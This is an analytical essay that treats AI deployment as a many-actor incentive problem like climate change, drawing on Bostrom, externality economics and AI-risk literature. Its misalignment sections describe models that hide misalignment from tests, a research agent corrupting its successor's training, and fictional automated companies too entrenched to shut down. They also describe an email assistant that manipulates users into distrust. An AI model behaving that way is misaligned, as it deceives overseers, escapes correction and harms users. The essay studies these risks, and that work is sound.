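# Misaligned AI deployment as a many-actor incentive problem like climate change

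## What a Type-2b vulnerability is, and how AI deployment might be one

A Type-2b vulnerability is a level of technology at which a great many actors have incentives to take slightly damaging actions whose combined effect would devastate civilization. The philosopher Nick Bostrom coined the term in *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), a paper about inventions that could ruin the civilization that makes them. He modeled it on climate change, in which no single car or power station does much harm and almost everyone has ordinary reasons to use one.

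Deploying artificial intelligence may be another case. Many developers release or run systems that might pursue aims nobody intended. Each developer takes a modest risk that makes sense for it individually, and the risks add up to a disaster that none of them would have chosen. If this description is right, it matters for the remedy, because economists have a well-developed theory of harms like climate change, and governments have long experience using taxes and liability rules against them.

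### The urn of inventions

Bostrom pictures human creativity as drawing balls from a giant urn. Most of the balls so far have been white, meaning beneficial, and some have been shades of grey. Nobody has yet drawn a black one, a technology that by default destroys the civilization that invents it. Bostrom attributes this to luck. Making an atomic bomb requires several kilograms of plutonium or highly enriched uranium, which are very hard to produce. If a sheet of glass, a piece of metal and a battery had been enough, any capable science student could have destroyed a city, and no government could have undone the discovery.

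The vulnerable world hypothesis is that the urn holds at least one black ball. More precisely, it is that continued technological development will at some point make the devastation of civilization extremely likely, unless civilization has sufficiently left what Bostrom calls the semi-anarchic default condition. He considers this an open question, but thinks it unreasonable to be at all confident that the hypothesis is false.

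The semi-anarchic default condition is roughly the world as it stands, and it has three features. First, preventive policing is limited. States cannot watch people closely enough to make it virtually impossible for a small group to do something that more than 99 per cent of the population strongly opposes. Second, global governance is limited. There is no reliable mechanism for protecting global commons or solving coordination problems between states, especially where vital security interests are at stake. Third, human motives vary widely. Many people and governments act largely from perceived self-interest, and a few people, the "apocalyptic residual", would destroy civilization even if doing so greatly harmed them. Ordinary self-interest is enough for a Type-2b vulnerability, even without the apocalyptic residual.

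Bostrom counts an event as "devastation" if it is at least as bad as the death of 15 per cent of humanity, or a fall in world GDP of more than half that lasts over a decade. Both thresholds are high by historical standards, though well short of extinction. The two world wars and the Spanish flu together killed less than half that share of the world's population, and the Great Depression cut world GDP by an estimated 15 per cent or less. Bostrom wanted a level of harm bad enough to outweigh reasonable objections to drastic remedies, such as much more surveillance or a much stronger world authority.

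Bostrom sorts vulnerabilities by how the disaster comes about. In Type-0, a technology carries a hidden risk and its inventors are unlucky. In Type-1, mass destruction becomes so easy that the apocalyptic residual can bring it about. In Type-2a, powerful actors can devastate civilization and have incentives to use that power, including by taking risks that endanger everyone. Bostrom's example is an imagined Cold War in which whichever superpower launched its nuclear weapons first would suffer relatively little damage. In Type-2b, "a great many actors face incentives to take some slightly damaging action", and the actions together devastate civilization. No single actor needs the power to do so alone.

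### Worse global warming

Bostrom's example is an imagined, worse version of climate change, because the real one was not bad enough to serve. The forecasts he treated as typical put the rise in average temperature between 2000 and 2100 at 3 to 4.5°C without significant action on emissions. He supposed instead that the climate was several times more sensitive to carbon dioxide than it is, so that the world faced a rise of 15 or 20°C.

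People in this imagined world drive, heat their homes and clear forest for the same reasons as people in ours, and only the physics that turns those choices into damage is different. Bostrom also imagines worse incentives, with fossil fuels more abundant and cheaper to extract, and clean energy more expensive. He also considers a delay, in which greenhouse gases build up for a long time with little visible effect before temperatures shoot up. Even then, he thinks, warming may not threaten civilization as a whole unless geoengineering (deliberate intervention to cool the planet) is also impossible.

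Bostrom concedes in a note that the example has a flaw. Carbon dioxide stood at about 4,000 parts per million in the Cambrian period, against about 410 when he wrote. If the climate were as sensitive as the example assumes, complex life would probably never have developed far enough to build power stations. He suggests chlorofluorocarbons as a more realistic example, because they trap heat very strongly and come almost entirely from industry. Governments phased them out because they destroy the ozone layer, but one can imagine them being useful on a far greater scale and affecting the climate only after a delay.

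Unilateral caution achieves almost nothing in a world like this, because one emitter's restraint barely changes the total. But the damage builds slowly, so a state can hold polluters to account afterwards rather than stop every harmful act in advance. The harder problem is getting enough states to adopt the rules when each would prefer to leave the restraint to others.

The incentive behind such a disaster can be very small. Bostrom imagines a private action, open to almost everyone, that saves each person who takes it a fraction X of their yearly income but causes civilizational devastation if half the world's population takes it. Few people would take the action at X = 0, and more would as X grows. Bostrom thinks it plausible that half of humanity would take it at a small X, perhaps less than 1 per cent. His indirect evidence is that most people give very little to global charity, which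 suggests that they will not pay much for the good of strangers. He admits that people might sacrifice more to avoid doing harm than to do good, which would make the figure higher.

As a rough illustration, consider what happens if X is 1 per cent and the devastation takes its milder form, a halving of world output for ten years. Over that decade, a person who takes the action saves a tenth of a year's income and loses five years' worth, so everyone would be better off if nobody took it. But the disaster needs about four billion participants, so one person who abstains gives up the whole saving and removes only one four-billionth of the cause. If we spread the total loss evenly over the participants, each of them causes a loss of about ten years of average income, a hundred times what he or she gains, and personally bears almost none of that loss.

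Greater altruism would help less than one might hope. Suppose a gain of 1 per cent was once enough to tempt half of people, and greater altruism raised that threshold to 2 per cent. Bostrom points out that this would prevent the disaster only if the private gain lay between 1 and 2 per cent.

### Harms that fall on other people

In economics, an externality is a cost or benefit of an action that falls on people other than the one who decides on it. The usual example is pollution, and *Externalities* (Helbling, 2017), a short introduction from the International Monetary Fund, uses it too. A factory owner weighs direct costs against profit and leaves out the neighbours' medical bills and the tourists who stay away. Because the owner's costs are lower than the costs to society, the factory produces too much.

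Internalizing such a cost means making the decision-maker bear it. The economist Arthur Pigou proposed that governments do this with a tax equal to the harm done to others, now known as a Pigouvian tax. Ronald Coase argued in 1960 that the people affected can sometimes solve the problem by bargaining among themselves. According to Helbling, this works only when property rights are clear, bargaining costs are low, and neither side is uncertain or knows more than the other. Helbling lists the atmosphere as a case where private bargaining is not feasible.

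A risk externality is a chance of harm imposed on others. Somebody who speeds through a residential street usually hits nobody, but exposes every pedestrian on it to a small probability of death without compensating them. If nobody is hit, there is no damage to measure, which makes this kind of externality harder to tax than smoke from a chimney. Bostrom describes a global version, in which a risk-taker gains profit or prestige while endangering the whole world, and he doubts that appeals for voluntary restraint would be very effective against it.

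In a commons problem, each user of a shared resource gains by overusing it, but all lose when everyone does. *Chapter 4 Market Failure*, an economics teaching text, illustrates this with a fishery. Each fisherman ignores the costs he imposes on the others, so fishing expands beyond the efficient level until the profits are gone.

A public good, such as clean air, is something that nobody can be excluded from using and that one person can use without leaving less for others. Markets tend to supply too little of such goods because whoever pays for them gets only a small part of the benefit. Safety from an AI catastrophe would also be a public good, because a company that spent heavily to prevent one would protect its competitors and their customers too, and could not charge them for it.

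### Misalignment and the limits of testing

A misaligned AI system pursues aims its developers and users did not intend. Developers train large AI models on data and feedback rather than writing out their behaviour line by line, so they cannot fully predict what the training will produce. In *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a review with contributions from more than 100 experts, Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) describe two ways training goes wrong.

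Sometimes the developer rewards an imperfect stand-in for the real goal. In one experiment, training AI systems with feedback on their answers made them better at convincing human evaluators that the answers were correct, but did not make the answers correct more often. In other cases, a system generalises wrongly from its training. Researchers trained an AI agent to collect a coin that was always in the same spot. When they moved the coin, the agent ignored it and went to the old location. "Get the coin" and "go to that spot" had produced identical behaviour during training, so the researchers could not have learned which goal the agent had by watching it in its training levels.

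Testing before release runs into the same difficulty on a larger scale. It catches faults, many of which developers can fix. But benchmarks sample particular tasks under particular conditions, and *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) notes that they may leave out the tools, users, permissions and incentives that determine how a system behaves elsewhere. Even when a test shows that a system can do something dangerous, developers learn little about when the system would attempt it.

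A newer problem, according to Bengio and colleagues, is that models more often distinguish tests from real use, so dangerous capabilities could go unnoticed before release. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (2026) goes further, saying that it is increasingly hard to tell a misaligned AI agent from an aligned one using current evaluations, partly because models are getting better at hiding their misalignment.

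A developer that has run all its tests therefore still faces some probability that the system is misaligned, and must decide whether to deploy it. Bengio and colleagues found no established mechanism for validating such decisions before release. Keeping the system in-house does not remove the danger, so "deployment" here means releasing an AI system publicly or using it inside the developer's own company. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* describes how a misaligned agent doing AI research could corrupt its successor's training data and so make the successor misaligned too.

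### The four claims

Whatever probability of harm remains after testing falls mostly on people who had no part in the decision, so deployment creates a risk externality. That alone does not make it a Type-2b vulnerability, and Bostrom himself classed a race to build superintelligent machines as Type-2a. The comparison with "worse global warming" depends on four claims:

1. Many actors matter. The danger has to come from the choices of a great many developers or users, so that a handful of them could not remove it by stopping.
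2. Each gains by taking the risk. This has to hold even for a developer that counts its own exposure, since the people who run an AI company would live through the same catastrophe as everyone else, whereas an emitter feels almost nothing of the warming that his or her own fuel causes.
3. Each contribution is small. A single deployment may add only slightly to the danger, but if one system could do the whole of the damage by itself, the likeness to a car exhaust is weak.
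4. The sum is catastrophic, in the sense that the combined effect reaches Bostrom's threshold and does not stop at a long list of lesser accidents.

The sum in the last claim could arise in two ways. One is that actual damage builds up. *Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (2024) defends an "accumulative" hypothesis of this sort, that several AI risks compound and cascade over time until they amount to an existential catastrophe, without any one decisive event caused by an extremely powerful system.

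Alternatively, the risk of catastrophe could accumulate across deployments even though the harm does not. If each of *n* deployments has an independent probability *p* of causing a catastrophe, the probability of at least one catastrophe is 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ. If *p* is one in a thousand, a single deployment looks like a reasonable gamble, but 700 deployments raise the probability of at least one catastrophe to about 50%. One deployment would then do all the harm, whereas every tonne of carbon dioxide warms the planet a little.

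## Does AI deployment fit the definition?

Bostrom would probably say that AI deployment does not fit the definition, since he put the race to superintelligence (AI far more capable than any human) under Type-2a. In a note to his paper, he explains that competition could force the leading developer either to launch its AI before it is safe or to give up its lead to a rival willing to take greater risks. This scenario involves few actors, and one launch is enough to cause a disaster.

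The note belongs to a thought experiment about the first atomic bomb. In 1942 the physicist Edward Teller worried that a nuclear explosion might ignite the atmosphere. Robert Oppenheimer, the head of the Los Alamos laboratory, ordered calculations, which indicated that it would not. Bostrom supposes that they had instead shown a 1 per cent chance of ending all life on Earth, and that settling the question would have taken another ten years. The project's leaders would have wanted to wait, but they would also have feared that Hitler would not wait, so they might have tested the bomb anyway. Bostrom counts this case as Type-2a because a few powerful actors have incentives to impose a risk of total destruction on everyone else. It qualifies even though nobody wants a catastrophe and there is a 99 per cent chance that none happens.

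He separates such cases from plain bad luck by asking what the actors would have done if they could have coordinated. If they would have gone ahead anyway, wrongly believing that the benefits outweighed the risks, the vulnerability is Type-0. An AI disaster could be Type-0 if every developer underestimated the danger and a single world authority with the same information would have approved the same releases. Better incentives would then do little good. But some of the people closest to the technology describe a coordination problem. A 2026 statement, which Jack Clark, a co-founder of the AI company Anthropic, reproduces on his website, warns that society may need the option to buy time, but that each company and country is under "intense competitive pressure" not to slow down alone. The chief executives of Anthropic and Safe Superintelligence are among those who signed it. People who sign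 such a statement presumably think they would be more cautious if their rivals were too.

The remaining choice is between Type-2a and Type-2b. Bostrom's test is whether any actor can do something destructive enough to devastate civilization. In "worse global warming", he writes, "no such actor need exist". A thousand states that could each launch a devastating first strike would still be a Type-2a vulnerability, so the classification depends on how the actors' contributions combine rather than on how many actors there are. Damage could build up, small risks taken by many developers could add up, or the most reckless developer could cross a hidden limit.

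The answer also determines how strict a remedy has to be. In his "worse global warming" scenario, Bostrom considers it tolerable for a few polluters to evade regulation. But if a single launch is enough to devastate civilization, a regulator has to prevent every such launch.

### Damage that accumulates

In *Two Types of AI Existential Risk*, the philosopher Atoosa Kasirzadeh defends the accumulative hypothesis, which holds that smaller AI harms wear down society until some event triggers a collapse. Kasirzadeh compares this process with the build-up of greenhouse gases. The paper contrasts the hypothesis with the view of the philosopher Toby Ord, who defines an existential catastrophe as a single decisive event. Ord has made much the same distinction as Bostrom, though about other dangers. He notes that a handful of powerful actors control nuclear weapons, whereas climate change results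 from the combined small effects of everyone's choices.

Kasirzadeh illustrates the idea with a scenario set in 2040. Criminals have turned household devices into networks for attacking infrastructure. Fabricated videos and text have made rational public debate nearly impossible, governments watch their citizens closely, and automation has eliminated nearly 40 per cent of pre-2025 jobs. Civilization survives all of this, but then an AI-driven cyberattack hits power grids on three continents at once. Already unstable markets collapse, disinformation makes it harder to restore order, and governments are too busy with unrest at home to help each other. Regional conflicts grow into larger wars.

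The scenario is Type-2b because the attackers could not have ended civilization without the earlier damage, since a healthier society might have recovered from the same blackouts. It fits the type less clearly than global warming does, because an attack on three continents is much more than a slight contribution. Misalignment also plays only a small part, as much of the earlier harm comes from criminals, propagandists and governments whose AI does what they want.

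Kasirzadeh considers the obvious objection that civilizations have collapsed before without ending humanity, and replies that failures now spread much further, as when a COVID-19 outbreak in one region disrupted the whole world. The pandemic is rather weak support for Kasirzadeh's conclusion, since the world economy recovered. But Bostrom's definition of devastation requires less than Kasirzadeh is trying to establish, because a decade-long halving of world output would count even if recovery followed.

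A loss of control can involve both a build-up and a sudden trigger. *The Loss of Control Playbook* (2025) describes how people might put advanced AI into high-stakes roles, with wide permissions, until society reaches a "state of vulnerability" in which a catalyst can by itself bring about a loss of control. But the same catalyst would have done much less harm before the build-up. It therefore makes sense to apply Bostrom's test by asking what an actor could have done if nobody else had contributed. Otherwise, "worse global warming" would count as a Type-2a vulnerability if one last tonne of carbon dioxide set off an abrupt rise in temperature.

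Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) present the clearest Type-2b case in *Gradual Disempowerment*. They observe that economies and states serve people fairly well partly because they need people to function. Firms need workers, who then have wages to spend. Governments that rely on taxes have reason to keep their citizens productive, and even a dictator needs people to staff the security forces. AI that replaces workers, officials and soldiers weakens this dependence. A firm that insists on human oversight loses business to firms that do not, and states face similar pressure from rival states.

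"Rentier states", which live on oil revenue and can give their citizens less attention, are a partial precedent. Kulveit and colleagues also argue that we cannot rely on the different parts of society to correct each other. If AI took over most jobs and the government supported everyone out of the proceeds, people would come to depend on the state for income just as the state stopped depending on them for revenue. In the worst case, AI-run businesses would outbid people for land, energy and raw materials, and many could no longer afford basic necessities.

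Each firm that adopts AI in this story has an ordinary commercial reason to do so, contributes almost nothing to the outcome, and could not prevent it by abstaining. That closely matches Bostrom's definition. But as Kulveit and colleagues point out, the drift can occur even while every AI system follows its own specification, so the argument does not require misaligned AI. It is also unclear whether the milder version would count as devastation. People would lose influence while the economy boomed and crime fell, so Bostrom's two measures of devastation, deaths and world GDP, would show little harm.

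Critch and Russell's *TASRA* (2023) comes closer to combining many actors with misalignment. It sorts large-scale AI risks by who is accountable, and one category covers harms for which no one in particular is to blame. In the "flash crash" of 2010, trading algorithms from many companies interacted and cut the value of the US stock market by more than a trillion dollars within minutes. Humans were able to reverse the damage. The episode suggests that harm from many contributors can happen quickly, whereas Bostrom's claim that states can hold polluters accountable afterwards relies on harm building up slowly.

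Critch and Russell also tell a fictional story in which companies gradually hand their management over to software. The software has learned its goals by imitating business leaders, and pursues some mixture of profit, size, market share and status. The automated companies increasingly trade with each other because human-run firms are slower. By the time people are sure that these goals conflict with human survival, the companies supply so many basic needs that nobody can shut them down, and they then deplete farmland, drinking water and oxygen. Here the systems pursue aims that nobody intended, and no single company could have caused the disaster. The story shows that a misaligned Type-2b catastrophe is conceivable, but gives no reason to think that one is likely.

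Many small harms can come from a single actor. In another story in *TASRA*, a company with over a billion users releases an email assistant that learns from their feedback. Users accept its suggestions more often when it makes them nervous about the people they are writing to, so it gradually leads much of the population to distrust one another. Each message does a little damage, as each car journey does. But the company could end the problem by changing its product, whereas no single car owner could stop climate change.

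### Many small chances of one catastrophe

The blog of AI Impacts, a research organization, compares AI development to a Trojan horse race. Cities are hauling wooden horses through their gates, racing to finish before their enemies, and nobody knows whether a given horse holds treasure or enemy soldiers. If each horse is probably harmless, the danger comes mainly from the number of horses.

If each release causes a catastrophe with probability *p*, the chance that *N* independent releases all pass safely is (1 − *p*)ᴺ. With *p* = 0.1 per cent and *N* = 500, that is about 61 per cent, so the chance of catastrophe is about 39 per cent. Adding up the 500 risks would give 50 per cent, which is too high because it repeatedly counts cases in which several releases would each have been fatal.

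From the developer's point of view, this looks a lot like climate change, because cancelling one of the 500 releases lowers the total risk by only about 0.06 percentage points. But "slightly damaging" is a strange description of such a release. Bostrom's threshold of 15 per cent of humanity is about 1.2 billion people, and a 0.1 per cent chance of killing that many amounts to 1.2 million expected deaths. If four billion people together caused the same disaster by each doing something slightly harmful, each would be responsible for about a third of a death. For a release to do as little expected harm, its chance of causing a catastrophe would have to be about one in four billion, and the total risk would become large only after billions of releases.

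A gamble of this kind is Type-2a by Bostrom's test, because any one of the 500 developers could cause the entire disaster, and investigators could in principle identify the release responsible afterwards and clear the other 499. But it also resembles Type-2b in an important way. The risk would be 0.1 per cent if only one developer took the gamble, and it reaches 39 per cent only because the gamble appeals to so many. Bostrom makes a similar point about global warming, which would not be a problem if only a small fraction of the people able to drive or cut down trees did so. It therefore seems fairest to call the developers' gamble a mixed case.

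Gambles also differ from pollution in that the risk does not carry over from one to the next. Carbon dioxide emitted decades ago is still warming the planet, whereas a release that has run its course without incident does not make the next one more dangerous. If all developers stopped after 400 safe releases, the risk would fall almost to zero, but not entirely, because systems already in use can still fail. It may be more accurate to let *N* count months of operation, in which case the total risk keeps growing even when nobody releases anything new.

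### When models share a flaw

The figure of 39 per cent depends on the releases being independent, but developers use similar architectures and training methods, and much of the same text from the internet. If the whole 0.1 per cent risk came from a single flaw in the standard training method, either all 500 systems would be safe or the first release would be fatal. The total risk would then be 0.1 per cent, the same as for a single release.

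But the total stays that low only if the risks overlap almost completely. If half of each release's risk came from a common flaw and half from flaws unique to that release, the total for 500 releases would be about 22 per cent. If nine-tenths came from the common flaw, the total would still be about 5 per cent, or fifty times the risk of one release.

Several studies have measured how often AI models fail together. Tieman and Markou (2026), in *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*, gave 38 models questions from ten benchmarks and counted how often two models chose the same wrong answer. On a scale where zero means no more agreement than chance and one means the most possible, pairs whose writing had the most similar structure averaged 0.167, and the least similar pairs averaged 0.086. Even quite different models therefore shared some errors,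 though far from all.

*Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026), a paper on AI models that write, defend and test software, describes an experiment by Nogueira and colleagues that found a similar result in programming. The experiment used twelve models and 224 problems. Programs from different models failed the same tests far more often than they would have if their faults were independent. Combining five programs by majority vote improved reliability less than half as much as it would have with independent faults. The paper also cites research showing that errors become more correlated as models become more capable, so the problem may be getting worse.

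The highest figures come from forecasting. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) compared GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini, models from three companies, on 568 yes-or-no questions about events whose outcomes were already known, and found correlations of 0.74 to 0.82 between their errors. These numbers probably overstate how alike the models are, because when something surprising happens, every forecaster is wrong in the same direction, even those who have never shared any data. *The Subjectivity of Monoculture* (2026) argues more generally that such measurements depend on what one assumes independent models would do, and on which models and questions one includes.

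All of this evidence concerns wrong answers rather than misaligned goals, and two models that make the same mistake about chemistry may still differ in whether they would resist being shut down. The studies make full independence hard to believe, but none suggests complete overlap. For a given *p*, the total risk from many releases therefore probably lies between those two extremes.

Shared flaws make a series of gambles less dangerous, but they can make disaster more likely when damage accumulates. Suppose 1,000 deployed systems each have a 1 per cent chance of failing badly in a given year, and society can cope with any number of failures below 100 at once. If the failures are independent, about ten systems fail each year and the number practically never reaches 100. If all the systems share one flaw, there is a 1 per cent chance every year that all 1,000 fail together.

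Users have little reason to take this into account when they choose a model. *Monoculture Robust Learning* (2026) traces the idea to Kleinberg and Raghavan, who showed in 2021 that a shared scoring rule can look like the best choice to each decision-maker and still leave society worse off, because everyone who uses it makes the same mistakes. A hospital that buys the most accurate model is acting sensibly, but if every hospital, bank and power company buys the same one, each purchase makes a simultaneous failure slightly worse. No single buyer could cause that failure, so these purchases are closer to Type-2b than the model's release is.

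A flaw shared by all releases also changes how much developers can learn from a good safety record. If each release carries a known and independent 0.1 per cent risk of catastrophe, developers learn nothing about the next release from 500 safe ones. But suppose there is a 90 per cent chance that the standard method is completely safe and a 10 per cent chance that it leaves each release with a 1 per cent risk. The average risk of a first release is still 0.1 per cent, and the risk of at least one catastrophe in 500 releases is about 10 per cent. After 500 releases without a catastrophe, the chance that the method is unsafe would have fallen below 0.1 per cent. That would be very reassuring if the next system were like the earlier ones, but much less so if it were far more capable, since a method that controls weak systems may not control strong ones.

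### A limit that the most reckless developer crosses

AI may be safe up to some level of capability and disastrous beyond it, and nobody knows where that threshold lies. Suppose it is equally likely to be anywhere on a scale from 0 to 100, and five developers stop at 10, 12, 15, 20 and 40. The probability of disaster is 40 per cent, and it depends entirely on the developer that goes furthest. It would still be 40 per cent if the other four closed down, but would fall to 20 per cent if that developer had stopped at 20. Economists call this a weakest-link problem, because the least careful participant determines everybody's safety.

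The most reckless developer may be mistaken about the danger rather than greedy or indifferent. Bostrom refers to the "unilateralist's curse", which arises when several actors share the same goals but judge the facts differently. Each would act only if it thought acting was wise, but any of them can act alone, so the outcome depends on whoever is most optimistic. The more actors there are, the more likely it is that at least one will badly underestimate the danger. Adding developers would therefore increase the risk, even though their contributions don't add up as emissions do.

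This is a Type-2a vulnerability with more actors. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute hold an extreme version of the view. According to AI Frontiers' *Summary of “If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies”* (2025), they argue that losing control is the default result of building superhuman AI, and that even an AI as capable as a "moderately genius human" could defeat humanity, since it could work faster than people and copy itself almost instantly. If they are right, it makes little difference whether three companies or three hundred build such a system, because one system would be enough to defeat humanity, and no step past the limit would be only slightly damaging.

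The people involved may still feel that their own part is insignificant. *Making Sense of the Death Race*, a page on the website of Yudkowsky and Soares's book, describes a hypothetical OpenAI researcher who recognizes the danger. In this example, OpenAI will probably destroy the world even if the researcher resigns, and if OpenAI shuts down, Google will do it instead. A driver might reason similarly about giving up a car, but the driver's exhaust really is a tiny part of the cause. OpenAI would be the whole cause, and it seems not to matter only because another company would take its place. Removing one of the two companies would achieve nothing, but removing both would solve the problem if there were no others, whereas removing two drivers would hardly affect the climate.

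Developers that stay below the limit can still help push others across it. They publish methods that rivals can use, and their products put commercial pressure on everyone else. Many small contributions like these might lead one developer to a launch that devastates civilization. The incentives before the launch would then resemble those behind climate change, even though a single developer would carry out the launch itself.

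### If very many people could build dangerous AI

The number of potential builders could grow a great deal. Bergal, in *AGI in a vulnerable world*, considers a future in which very many people can build unsafe artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI with roughly human abilities across most kinds of thinking, before anyone knows how to build a safe version. Several conditions would make this more likely:

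- Safe AGI is considerably harder to build than unsafe AGI.
- Progress depends mainly on software and not on access to large amounts of computing power.
- The computing power available to individuals grows quickly, and unsafe AGI turns out to be a fairly direct extension of existing techniques.
- Organizations cannot keep their software secret for long.

Bergal adds a related danger, that the first AGI may be safe but unable to protect the world from unsafe systems that soon follow.

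When Bergal was writing, smaller teams were reproducing impressive results soon after the largest organizations, with far fewer resources, and researchers tended to share their work openly. Cutting-edge models have since become very expensive. Second Thoughts' *From Compute Overhang to Compute Crunch* puts the cost of one in the billions of dollars and counts only five companies that have been able to spend that much. This does not rule out Bergal's scenario, because if imitators can follow at a fraction of the price, a dangerous capability may be confined to those five companies only briefly.

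Bergal's scenario involves many actors, but it fails Bostrom's test for Type-2b because each builder could cause the disaster alone. It also differs from the usual Type-2a case, in which the dangerous actors are powerful states or similar actors. In some respects it is closest to Type-1, where mass destruction has become easy. But Type-1 requires people who are willing to destroy civilization, and the builders in Bergal's scenario might only want to make money. This probably makes matters worse, because people with ordinary motives are much more common.

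If 10,000 groups could build such a system, and each independently had a 0.1 per cent chance of breaking a law against it, the probability that at least one would break it is over 99.99 per cent. A carbon tax that 99.9 per cent of emitters obeyed would be very successful, but the same rate of compliance here would be close to useless. The only adequate remedies would be to keep the capability out of most people's hands or to find a defence against it.

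### The comparison with climate change

The likeness between AI and climate change depends on which of these mechanisms is at work, and some features matter more than others.

| Feature | Climate change | AI deployment | Effect on the analogy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of actors | Billions of people and firms burn fuel | Few companies build the most capable systems; a great many people and firms use them | Weak for catastrophes that only a frontier system could cause, stronger for harms that build up through use |
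| Measurability | A tonne of carbon dioxide has the same effect wherever it comes from | There is no agreed unit of misalignment, and estimates of catastrophic risk vary widely | Weaker, because a regulator has no obvious quantity to cap or tax |
| Build-up or sudden event | Mostly gradual, with a possibility of abrupt change | Gradual erosion, a single catastrophe, or erosion followed by a trigger | Good for gradual erosion, poor for a single catastrophe |
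| Delay | Years to centuries | Minutes to decades | Weaker if harm comes quickly, since penalties may arrive too late |
| Reversibility | Carbon dioxide stays in the air for centuries | A developer can withdraw a system it hosts, but cannot recall a model that others have copied | Mixed: early mistakes may be easier to correct than emissions, and late ones impossible |
| Traceability | The source of emissions is easy to find, but nobody can tie a particular flood to a particular car | Investigators may trace one failure to one system, but not harm that arises from many systems together | Poor for a single failure, where blame is clearer, and good for accumulated harm |
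| Benefits to others | Fuel users and their customers gain from cheap energy | Users gain, and scientific or medical advances may benefit people who never pay for them | The basic trade-off is similar, but restraint could cost third parties more |

Measurement is probably the most serious of these difficulties. Carbon dioxide is harmless in small amounts, and nobody can feel the warming from one journey, but an inspector can estimate a power station's emissions from the fuel it burns. In a similar example from *TASRA*, the lead in a single meal may be far too little for anyone to notice, but years of such meals can damage mental health. Food regulators can deal with this because they know what to test for. With AI, even the slow harms lack a good measure. Kulveit and colleagues propose tracking indicators such as the share of major corporate decisions that AI systems make, but they concede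 that society often has no outside reference point for judging how well its institutions serve people.

AI deployment and climate change differ less in reversibility than they first appear to. A company can switch off an AI service within hours, which is far easier than taking back a century of emissions, but it may be unwilling to once customers depend on the service. Critch and Russell point to the fossil-fuel industry, which humans built and now find very hard to regulate or shut down, partly because oil companies have interfered with the regulators. They expect that an AI industry could behave the same way, and more quickly. Climate change is therefore a useful warning even for someone who thinks the physical comparison is poor.

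Both release and restraint can benefit people other than the developer. A developer usually captures only part of the value of a medical discovery made with its AI, so treating its profits as the whole benefit of a release would understate what society gives up through restraint. But a developer that finds a serious flaw in its own system before release may have found the same flaw in everyone else's, and publishing the discovery could protect the whole world with little extra effort. Climate policy has no close equivalent, because after an operator measures a power station's carbon dioxide emissions, that station and every other one still have to stop emitting.

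## Why a developer who shares the danger might still take the risk

An AI developer, unlike most polluters, would suffer along with everyone else if the worst happened. That gives it a reason to be cautious, but the strength of that reason depends on how much the developer stands to gain and how much of the total loss it would bear.

### Risks that seem worth taking

In AI Impacts' *Incentives to create AI systems known to pose extinction risks* (2022), Katja Grace argues that people with normal values might knowingly deploy AI that endangers humanity. Someone can badly want humanity to survive and also want money or a successful career. If an action is almost sure to bring those things and only slightly raises the chance of extinction, or if extinction would come much later, the person can expect to enjoy the benefits.

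In one of Grace's examples, a person can hire an AI lawyer for $100 or a human lawyer for $10,000. The person believes that the AI lawyer has bad motives and that the gradual shift of resources to such systems is disempowering humanity. But one purchase adds very little to the problem, and the human lawyer costs $9,900 more, so the person hires the AI. This is close to a pure Type-2b case because many customers face the same choice and no single customer has much effect.

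In Grace's other example, the leader of an AI project must either deploy the largest model so far or try to call the project off. The leader believes that models become an existential threat at some unknown scale, and gives this one a 1 per cent chance of being the dangerous one. The leader values humanity's future highly, but less than ten times as much as their own career. A 1 per cent chance of losing that future therefore counts for less than a tenth of a career, and calling off the project would be a bigger loss than that. This is a Type-2a case by Bostrom's test, since a single model might be enough to cause the catastrophe.

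Grace expects choices like these to be common if advanced AI is dangerous. The harm may arrive decades after the decisions that caused it, and people usually care much less about future strangers than about themselves today. Many people say they do not intrinsically care whether humanity survives in the long run. A misaligned system can also be useful for years. An AI that aggressively maximizes coal production would suit a mining company well until the AI had enough resources and control to mine on a destructive scale.

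### The company's loss and everyone's loss

Suppose releasing an AI system would earn a company $1 billion and raise the probability of a catastrophe that kills everyone by 0.01 percentage points. The owners value what they would lose, including their own lives, at $10 billion. Their expected loss is 0.01 per cent of that, or $1 million. This is a thousandth of the profit, so they still have a strong reason to release the system.

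If we value each of eight billion lives at $1 million, a catastrophe would cost $8,000 trillion, and the expected cost of the release is $800 billion. The owners bear about one part in 800,000 of that expected cost.

The highest risk that either side should accept is the gain divided by the loss. For the owners, this is $1 billion divided by $10 billion, or 10 per cent. For society, it is about one in eight million if the company's profit is the only benefit. If the release is worth another $50 billion to users, the total benefit is $51 billion and society's limit rises to about six in a million, which is still more than 15,000 times lower than the owners' limit.

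| Added risk of catastrophe | Owners' expected loss | Society's expected loss | Who gains from the release, counting users' benefits |
|---|---|---|---|
| One in ten million | $1,000 | $800 million | Both |
| One in a million | $10,000 | $8 billion | Both |
| 0.01 per cent | $1 million | $800 billion | Owners only |
| 1 per cent | $100 million | $80 trillion | Owners only |
| 20 per cent | $2 billion | $1,600 trillion | Neither |

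So the owners' interests conflict with society's only when the risk is between roughly six in a million and 10 per cent. Below that range the release is good for everyone, and above it the owners fear for themselves enough not to go ahead.

These figures are invented, but the gap would remain even if they changed a lot. If the owners also valued the survival of the rest of humanity at ten times their own loss, their limit would fall to about 0.9 per cent, still over a thousand times society's. A delay would raise the owners' limit. If the catastrophe came 30 years after the release and they discounted the future at 5 per cent a year, their $10 billion loss would count for only $2.3 billion today, and their limit would rise to about 43 per cent. Society's limit would be even lower if the calculation included future generations or valued a life at more than a million dollars, which is low by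 the standards of rich countries.

### The objection that everyone shares the benefits too

Sharpe (2025), in *What if we just…didn't build AGI?*, describes the AI race as a coordination problem. Everyone might privately think it madness to race ahead without robust guarantees of safety, but nobody wants to urge caution while others push forward. Matthew Barnett disputed this in a comment on the EA Forum, an effective altruism discussion site. He argued that AI companies cannot dump the risk of extinction on outsiders as a factory dumps waste into a river, because their founders and employees would die too and billions of dollars in equity would vanish. The main benefits, such as higher incomes and earlier medical breakthroughs, would also spread far beyond the winning company. Each company would therefore already weigh much of what matters to society.

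Barnett supports this with a model by the economist Chad Jones, in which a planner acting for society weighs faster economic growth against a one-time risk of extinction. The model is good for studying how much risk society should accept. But it can't show whether a company would make the same choice, because it has only one decision-maker and so leaves out the difference between a company and society.

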